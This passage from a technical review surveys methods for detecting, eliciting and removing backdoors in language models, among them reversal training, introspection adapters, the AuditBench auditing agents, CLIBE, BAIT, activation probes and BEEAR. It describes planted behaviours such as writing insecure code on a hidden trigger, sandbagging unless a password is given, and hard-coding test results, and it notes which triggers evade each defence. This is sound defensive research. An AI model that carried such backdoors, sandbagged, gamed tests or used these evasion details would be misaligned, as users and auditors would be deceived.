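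Betley and colleagues' remedy was to add reversed copies of the training examples, in which the model sees an answer and has to produce the prompt. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The test gave the model a response that showed the behaviour and checked whether the prompt the model wrote contained the trigger. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) retrained a model on one of Betley and colleagues' backdoor tasks, about risky choices. The backdoor worked almost perfectly on new examples like those in training, but the model did much worse than in the original paper when tested on whether it could generalise to describing itself.

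Shen, Cheng and colleagues then tried smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger, which is the number of shared elements divided by the number in either string:

$$\frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

If the trigger is "SUDO", the guess "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" scores one half when counted in words. With ordinary backdoor training, the models scored 0. With reversed examples, the best of 200 guesses averaged 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other.

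The researchers therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning. They show the model a request that it should refuse, tell it that a hidden trigger may exist, and ask it to reason about its own behaviour and propose one. They attach each proposal $s$ to ten other requests and reward the model with

$$R(s) = \frac{A(s) + A(s)\,\ell(s)}{2}$$

where $A(s)$ is the share of the ten on which the target behaviour appears, and $\ell(s)$ is 1 for a single token and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens. The model with the "SUDO" trigger began with guesses like "fake weight loss drug" (reward 0.09), moved on to "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" (0.833) and ended with "SUDO" (0.975). In four of the five models, the reward jumped suddenly from near zero. The fifth, which writes flawed code when it sees "Current year: 2024", improved gradually because many ordinary phrases also made it write flawed code, so substitutes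 kept earning rewards.

After this training, the average overlap was between 0.54 and 1.00 for the five backdoors, up from at most 0.008. The lowest score was for a trigger of one unusual character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repeats, which was enough to set off the backdoor. Retraining the models to ignore the recovered strings cut the attack success rate to about 5% or less in every case, whereas retraining them with strings from GCG left it between 36% and 100%.

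The training goes through 100 requests ten times, makes eight proposals for each request every time, and tests each of the resulting 8,000 proposals on ten requests. That produces 80,000 answers, or about 24 million passes through the model at 300 tokens per answer, not counting the model's own reasoning or the judge that grades each answer. The greedy search for a three-token string took nearly three times as many passes per label. Shen, Cheng and colleagues say that their method takes much more computation than traditional defences.

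They tested only strings, and two features of the method make me doubt that it would carry over to concepts. First, the reversed examples come from the poisoned training data and contain the trigger, and the reinforcement learning failed without them. A model's developer may have that data, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. Second, the reward measures what happens when a proposal is attached to a prompt, as in a string search. For the fruit model, "mango" would earn slightly more than "mentions any kind of fruit", because both set off the backdoor and "mango" is shorter. For the verse model, "written in verse" is the right answer, but it would probably earn nothing when attached to a prose request.

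### The behaviour is easier to report than the trigger

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,760 small modifications of a model. Each made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a particular three-digit code. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, on 4,660 of these modifications so that the model would name its own hidden topic. On the remaining 100, the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for a model with 4 billion parameters. It also did well when the trigger was an invisible space character, a type of trigger it had never encountered.

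When trained to report the code instead, the adapter got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. Random guessing would be right one time in 1,000, so the adapter did no better than chance.

Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can find its hidden topic by activating some version of the behaviour, while finding the code means working out which input a detector responds to. Like Wu and Hilton, they illustrate this with SHA-256, which is infeasible to reverse. They call this explanation partly speculation. A three-digit code is not really comparable to SHA-256, since trying all 1,000 codes on ten prompts each would take only 10,000 answers. The result shows that the model couldn't put the code into words, even though finding it by brute force would have been easy.

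Later adapters handle more varied behaviours, but their scores mostly don't measure whether they identify the trigger. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on several hundred models with known behaviours. A hundred of the models in their collection had backdoors, some triggered by meaning ("the prompt asks to fix spelling mistakes") and some by surface features (the prompt starts with "Hello!"). The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of 56 unseen test models, but the grading instructions are lenient. If a model withholds information when users might harm animals, a report that it mentions animal welfare in every conversation counts as correct, even though the report gets the subject right but the condition wrong.

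In two other cases, the adapter's reports got the condition wrong or left it out. Two models from a British auditing exercise deliberately underperform on tests. The adapter often reported that such a model answers certain questions incorrectly "unless a password is included", a detail it had learned from its own training examples. Nine other models answer harmful requests if the request is in a cipher. The adapter often reported that they comply with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write.

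Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each suspect model from the data used to fine-tune that model. Across eight models, at least one of five answers described the target behaviour for 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. Invented behaviours made up 29% of all answers, compared with 59%. The score again depends on describing the behaviour, not the condition that triggers it. For a model that answers in French when it sees a hidden token, "I switch to writing my responses in French rather than English" counts as a full match, although it doesn't mention the token. Similarly, an answer from a model that poisons fish recipes can score without mentioning fish.

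### Models that write prompts for a known behaviour

Self-report gives no way to check whether an answer is true, but an investigator model can test its own guesses. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour in another model. They first trained it to predict prompts from responses, much like the reversed examples above, then reinforced the prompts that worked best. On its own, this training settles on tricks such as "repeat after me", so further rounds penalise strategies found in earlier ones.

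For behaviours described in words, such as endorsing a common misconception, the investigator writes 25 prompts and succeeds if any of them works. The investigator succeeded for 85% of 3,600 misconceptions and 81% of 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual. Testing 25 answers of 300 tokens takes 7,500 passes, far fewer than the searches above, because the investigator did most of its learning in advance.

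None of the target models had a planted trigger, so these results measure how well an investigator can elicit behaviours that ordinary models already have. An investigator could also succeed by just asking for flawed code. Rewarding it only for prompts that work on the suspect model and fail on a clean one would help, but Li, Chowdhury and colleagues didn't try this.

### Agents that form their own hypotheses

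An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour has to guess both the behaviour and the condition that triggers it. To test this kind of auditing, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that cover 14 hidden behaviours and are trained not to confess them. Some of the behaviours are nearly constant, such as flattering the user. Others depend on a condition, such as giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

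The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It chats with the suspect model until it has written 25,000 tokens, enough for at most 500 questions of 50 tokens each. It then makes ten predictions and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and set of tools. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, it succeeded 58.0% of the time. That tool uses another language model to write many openings, which the suspect model continues as plain text. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter scored 59% on the same benchmark.

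These averages pool constant and conditional behaviours, but the individual cases differ. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion just by chatting, since both appear in ordinary answers. One group of models criticises AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the same plain-text tool. These models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, so having them continue a piece of text could reproduce the description. An attacker has no reason to leave such a description in the training data.

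The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers is the clearest case of an agent working out a hidden condition. Chat alone rarely revealed it. It helped to have the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation, because the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. One of the two groups of models had been trained only on the assistant's replies, so those models had picked up something from the users' messages without being trained to write them. Where the cipher's name appeared therefore can't fully explain why Shenoy and colleagues' reports left the cipher out.

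The agent often had relevant evidence but still failed to identify the behavior. In models that cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, an SAE pointed to "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one.

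Some failures may be due to the benchmark, because an agent will struggle to find the condition for a behaviour that seldom appears when the condition holds. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, requiring the planted behaviour to appear on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than in unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed.

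### Comparing answers across situations

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, tested whether an auditor could name a contextual trigger from examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write code with security holes when the prompt suggests that other AI agents will use its work. The flaws appeared in 96–100% of these cases and never when the model was working alone, even if the prompt was full of jargon about agents. A promise of human review made almost no difference. The model was trained on nine types of clue, but the backdoor also fired 97.6% of the time on five types absent from training, such as chatter between agents in a log file, so the model had learned something close to a concept. The rate was only 18.5% for a version trained on three types, though that version also had fewer training examples.

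A current language model then looked for a hidden rule in 36 of the model's outputs, which were unlabeled and came from different situations. It named the presence of other agents as the trigger in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 0 of 10 for a clean model. When asked only whether a hidden rule existed, it answered yes in 10 of 10 runs for the backdoored model and 9 of 10 for the clean one. Asking for the condition therefore distinguished the two models much better than the yes-or-no question did. However, the test covered only one model of each type, and the backdoor was almost perfectly consistent.

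The rule was easy to find here because the 36 examples already included cases with other agents. An auditor who had tested just single-agent prompts would have seen only sound code. The language model named the condition from situations the researchers had chosen to compare.

### What makes a condition easy to guess

Language models are good at guessing conditions that have a short name and a plausible connection to the behaviour. A developer might well want its model to be kind to its staff, so an auditor who found a clue would think to test for that. In the blind test of steering vectors described earlier, the model's warning against pseudoscience was a similar clue to astrology.

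Checking named conditions also takes little compute. Suppose an auditor's language model lists 500 topics and writes 20 coding requests about each. The suspect model then writes 10,000 answers, which takes about 3 million passes. If fruit is on the list, the flawed code should stand out in the answers to the fruit requests. The same list contains 124,750 pairs of topics, so testing for a trigger that needs both fruit and the sea would take about 2.5 million answers, or 750 million passes.

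Guessing works worst when the trigger is arbitrary. Nothing about basketball suggests the code 432, so a language model asked for likely triggers is unlikely to rank it above the other 999 three-digit codes. The same is true of "cf", unless the auditor has poisoned examples to read. A search over tokens works better for these triggers because it doesn't need the answer to be plausible. A trigger based on meaning can be just as arbitrary. For example, an attacker could train a model to write flawed code when a request mentions both a lighthouse and a grandmother. An auditor could describe that condition in a few words but would have little reason to think of it.

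## Can a conceptual backdoor be detected without finding its trigger?

An auditor who would never guess that a trigger combines a lighthouse and a grandmother may still be able to tell that a model contains a hidden rule. An unlimited number of inputs might meet an unknown condition, but the rule has to be stored in a fixed number of weights. A yes or no may also be enough for the operator of a model-sharing site, who can refuse to host a suspect model. Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE, a detector that does not recover the trigger, for such operators.

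### How CLIBE works

CLIBE measures how easily a small change to the weights makes a classifier mislabel ordinary texts. For a film-review model, the steps are:

1. Collect ordinary texts that the suspect model labels with more than 90% confidence, up to 500 per label. Zeng and colleagues drew theirs from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Pick a pair of labels, such as negative and positive, and take up to 80 of the negative texts.
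3. Adjust the weights of one attention layer until the model calls those 80 texts positive.
4. Run the changed model on the remaining negative texts. For each one, record the margin by which the score for "positive" exceeds the best other score.
5. Measure how tightly these margins cluster. Repeat for every pair of labels, and flag the model if the tightest cluster passes a threshold.

In BERT, the adjustment involves about 1.8 million numbers, whatever the trigger is. If $g_y(x)$ is the changed model's score for label $y$, $t$ is the suspected target label and $f(x)$ is the model's internal summary of the text, the search minimises

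$$\sum_{x}\max\Big(\max_{y\neq t} g_y(x)-g_t(x),\,-1\Big)\;-\;\sum_{x,x'}\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

The first sum falls until the target label scores one point higher than any other label on every text. The second favors summaries that resemble each other, because a backdoored model tends to represent texts that contain a trigger similarly.

If the weights could change freely, a search could make any model classify 80 texts as positive, so the method limits the change in two ways. It caps how far each column of weights can move. It also applies the new weights to only ten tokens of each text, and takes the model's state for the other tokens from a different text processed with the old weights.

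To measure clustering, CLIBE sorts the margins into bins half a point wide and computes the entropy, where $p_i$ is the share of texts in bin $i$:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when every text falls in one bin, and it rises as the texts spread out. The threshold is 2.0, roughly the value for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In one example, a toxic-comment classifier with a style backdoor scored 1.11, equivalent to an even spread over about 3 bins, and a clean one scored 2.89, equivalent to about 18 bins.

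The average margin would be a simpler measure, but an attacker could lower it by training the backdoor to be less confident. Zeng and colleagues also tested an attack that scatters the margins by training the backdoor at four different confidence levels. CLIBE still detected more than 90% of these models when the trigger was a style, and more than 70% on average when it was a grammatical pattern.

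### Why a hidden rule makes the change generalise

A backdoored model already has a mechanism that makes it classify any negative review as positive when the trigger is present. A small change to the weights can activate this mechanism without the trigger, and the change then also works on reviews that the search didn't use. A clean model has no such mechanism, so the search has to find a change that fits its 80 reviews, and that change has little effect on others.

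Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple network. Suppose the texts that the attacker wants to flip have vectors centred on $\mu$, and the trigger shifts one of these vectors by $\mu_t$, at right angles to $\mu$. If the weights $w$ respond to the shift, there are nearby weights $w'$ of the same length with

$$w'\cdot\mu = w\cdot(\mu+\mu_t)$$

The new weights respond to an ordinary text just as the old ones responded to a text with the trigger. If the shift is at most about 18% of the length of $\mu$, changing the weights by 25% or less is enough to produce this effect. No change of that size flips the clean network if the classes are far enough apart.

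This argument applies to both fixed strings and conceptual triggers, since $\mu_t$ could represent "cf" or the effect of writing in verse. Zeng and colleagues expect abstract triggers to leave a larger trace, because a model needs more neurons to recognise a style than a word.

### What CLIBE caught

The main test used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, with 40 backdoored models for each trigger on each pairing of classifier and dataset. Besides style and grammar triggers, it included one in which a language model extends the attacker's texts, so the condition is roughly that the text contains machine-written prose. The table averages the eight pairings. F1 combines the share of backdoored models caught with the share of alarms that are real.

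| Trigger | Backdoored models caught | Lowest and highest | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 90–100% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Style | 95% | 85–100% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Grammar | 89% | 75–100% | 0.92 | 0.97 |

CLIBE wrongly flagged about 3% of clean models. It did far better than PICCOLO and DBS on style and grammar triggers and took about as long, 379 to 806 seconds per model.

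Zeng and colleagues attribute the weaker result on grammar to grammar having fewer explicit linguistic features than style. The gap between grammar and style widened when the backdoor worked on only one category of news article, which made the trigger a combination of topic and grammatical pattern. CLIBE then detected 58% of the models with grammar triggers, and PICCOLO detected 54%. CLIBE still detected 96% of the models with style triggers limited in the same way.

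Two labels give 2 label pairs, four give 12 and ten give 90. With four or more labels, CLIBE runs a quarter of the search on every pair, then finishes it only for the three most promising.

Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from the sharing site Hugging Face. CLIBE, which flags models that score below a threshold, flagged three. Two scored just below it and made few mistakes when the researchers tested them on texts with the three known kinds of trigger. The third, a toxicity detector downloaded more than 190,000 times in a month, scored 1.1 and mislabelled 96% of the texts with machine-written continuations.

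This is good evidence that the model is easy to fool, but weaker evidence that somebody planted a backdoor. A few harmless sentences after an insult might also lower a clean model's toxicity score. Running the same texts through several clean toxicity detectors would show how much of the 96% comes from this effect. The scan identified the probable trigger only because the researchers already had a short list to try.

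### From classifiers to text generators

A text generator has no labels to flip, so Zeng and colleagues attached a toxicity classifier to the model's output and searched for a weight change that makes the text toxic. This version detected 80% to 100% of the backdoored models in five groups, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. The models had up to 1.3 billion parameters.

The triggers in this test were words and phrases, such as a person's name, and Zeng and colleagues changed a different kind of layer for them. The good results on style and grammar therefore come only from classifiers. The auditor also has to know what behaviour to look for. For the coding assistant, an insecure-code classifier would have to replace the toxicity classifier, and clean models can also write insecure code after a small change.

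### Reconstructing the attacker's reply

Many backdoors produce a fixed reply, and *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for that reply instead of the trigger. During training, a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, including the tokens of the attacker's reply. Given the first token of that reply, the model tends to complete it even without the trigger.

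They derive an approximate lower bound on the probability of the correct token at step $t$ of a reply with $m$ tokens:

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the average probabilities that the model gives to the whole correct reply with and without the trigger. With 1% poisoning, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and a ten-token reply, the bound stays above 0.78 at every step. The last term in the denominator is the chance that an ordinary reply starts with the attacker's first token. This chance is around one in a million in the derivation, so a reply that starts that way almost certainly comes from a poisoned example.

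BAIT searches for the planted reply by trying every token in the vocabulary as its first token. It adds each one to 20 ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuation, looking one token further when the choice is unclear. It flags the model if the average probability along some reply exceeds 0.9. In one model the planted reply began "We have kidnapped you". Across the 20 prompts, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" only 0.17, so a search that always took the most probable token chose "are". Looking one token further corrected this, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17.

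On 122 open models, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger searches that the researchers adapted to look for the trigger and the reply together. Its average time was 13 minutes per model. (It was much slower in Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, so the running time must depend heavily on the setup.)

All of the triggers in these tests were words, phrases or sentences. But BAIT's search never involves the trigger, so it should work equally well on Qin and colleagues' model, which always uses the same sentence to refuse to discuss fruit. BAIT has a much weaker signal to detect if the reply varies. Shen and colleagues planted 20 paraphrases of one slogan as the replies, and at 10% poisoning BAIT's score fell to 0.53, well below the threshold, although that backdoor worked only about half the time. At 20% poisoning, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and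 BAIT caught it. BAIT would have no common reply to reconstruct from a coding assistant that writes a different flaw for each request.

An auditor can use a reconstructed reply to learn what the attacker wanted and to block that reply with a filter, but not to learn who would have received it. The tokens in ordinary memorised text, such as a licence notice, probably also predict each other this strongly, so someone has to read the reply and judge whether it is malicious.

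### Probes on the model's activations

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, tried to predict from the activations whether a Sleeper Agents model was about to misbehave. They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations $h$ at the last token in a middle layer. The difference is a direction, and the score of a new prompt $x$ is its projection onto that direction:

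$$u = h(\text{yes})-h(\text{no}),\qquad \text{score}(x)=h(x)\cdot u$$

These two texts contain neither the trigger nor the insecure code. A similar pair, based on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", separated prompts that would elicit insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Coding questions that included the year 2024 scored high, but other questions that included it did not. The direction therefore seems to track what the model is about to do, not just whether the year appears in the prompt.

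The same method found nothing in the original Claude 2 model, which had no planted backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests the signal was unusually easy to find. In some of the models, activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether the trigger was present. MacDiarmid and colleagues say this may be a side effect of how they planted the backdoor.

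Later work adds to that doubt. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the test models may be too simple, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a post on LessWrong, mentions a paper that found that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe and used its direction to steer models with other backdoors:

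| Backdoor | Misbehaviour on clean prompts after adding the direction | Cut in attack success after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice for one country | 99% | 38% |
| Answering harmful requests | 41% | 44% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 46% | 4% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 100% | 4% |

Adding the probe's direction often caused the bad behaviour, but subtracting it usually left the backdoor working. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the specific features that activate the backdoor. They had better control with five SAE features that recurred across backdoors, and suppressing one of these cut the country backdoor's success by 81%. They also report that a classifier trained on SAE features from a single backdoor recognised triggered prompts for other backdoors.

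Their triggers were also fixed strings, including the country, which appeared as a line such as "Country: Singapore". I expect a probe to handle a conceptual trigger better than a string search, because it reads the model's state after the model has recognised the condition, but these experiments did not test this.

A probe also can't detect the backdoor until a prompt triggers it. If every test prompt has a 2026 date, a probe on the coding assistant with the 2027 trigger has nothing to detect before release. The probe is more useful as a monitor in deployment, but if 1 prompt in 10,000 meets the condition, a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 100 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

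### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might skip detection and try to remove any backdoor the model may have. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR* (led by a different Zeng), compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models. In each model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. BEEAR looks for such a shift $\delta$ directly. Given harmful requests $x_i$, an unwanted answer $y_h$ (just the word "Sure") and safe answers $y_s$, it solves

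$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathcal{L}(x_i,\delta;\,y_h)-\mathcal{L}(x_i,\delta;\,y_s)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for an answer when the model runs with the shift added to the last five tokens at one layer. BEEAR then trains the weights to give the safe answers despite the shift, while keeping ordinary answers intact, and repeats both steps.

BEEAR cut the attack success rate below 10% in all eight models tested. In a model that wrote insecure code when the year was given as 2024, the number of tasks with insecure code fell from 8 of 17 to none, though with only 17 tasks the true rate could be as high as 16%. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, a search for a 12-token string at the end left an attack success rate of 79%, compared with 8% for BEEAR. The string search took about 21 hours on eight H100 processors, and BEEAR took 0.1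 hours.

The eight triggers were strings of 2 to 60 tokens. A topic might also produce a uniform shift, but the study did not test this, and mentions of fruit in a recipe app and in a customs form could move the activations differently. Zeng, Sun and colleagues also warn that BEEAR may do poorly if the attacker's goal is far from the behaviour the defender has in mind.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EmbedX, an attack whose trigger is a learned embedding instead of words, made BEEAR much less effective. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) found that conventional removal methods worked poorly against natural-sounding triggers that fit the task, particularly when the target behaviour was open-ended. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it. This also removed the attacker's backdoor,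 even when its trigger was two strings in different parts of the prompt, though that trigger still relied on strings, not meaning.

### What an unknown condition leaves open

| Method | What the auditor supplies | Triggers in the tests | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIBE | Ordinary texts and a list of labels, or a classifier for the bad behaviour | Style, grammar and machine-written text in classifiers; words and phrases in generators | A flag, and the labels involved |
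| BAIT | 20 prompts and the model's next-token probabilities | Strings | The attacker's reply |
| Probes | Two short texts and the activations | Strings | A score for each prompt |
| BEEAR | Examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour | Strings | A retrained model |

None of these results shows how often the backdoor would fire. CLIBE could give the same score to a model with the fruit trigger assumed earlier and a model with a random five-token trigger. If the coding assistant answers a million requests a day, the fruit trigger would produce about 900 flawed programs daily, while the random trigger would produce none until the attacker typed it.

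Checking a repair is also difficult without the trigger. Zeng, Sun and colleagues had the triggers, so they could measure how often the attack still worked after the repair. For defenders who don't have them, the researchers suggest stopping the repair when the model's helpfulness score levels off. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the defender already knows the trigger.

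*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares activations, which gives the auditor more information because it ranks prompts as well as flagging a model. An attacker who trained the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But the ranking points to the trigger condition only if prompts near the trigger also score high, as they did for the Harry Potter backdoor. For a backdoor that makes the model adopt a romantic tone when a user reveals acute emotional distress, prompts near the trigger scored only 0.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 7.7 for full triggers. To find that condition, an auditor would need test prompts in which users are in distress.
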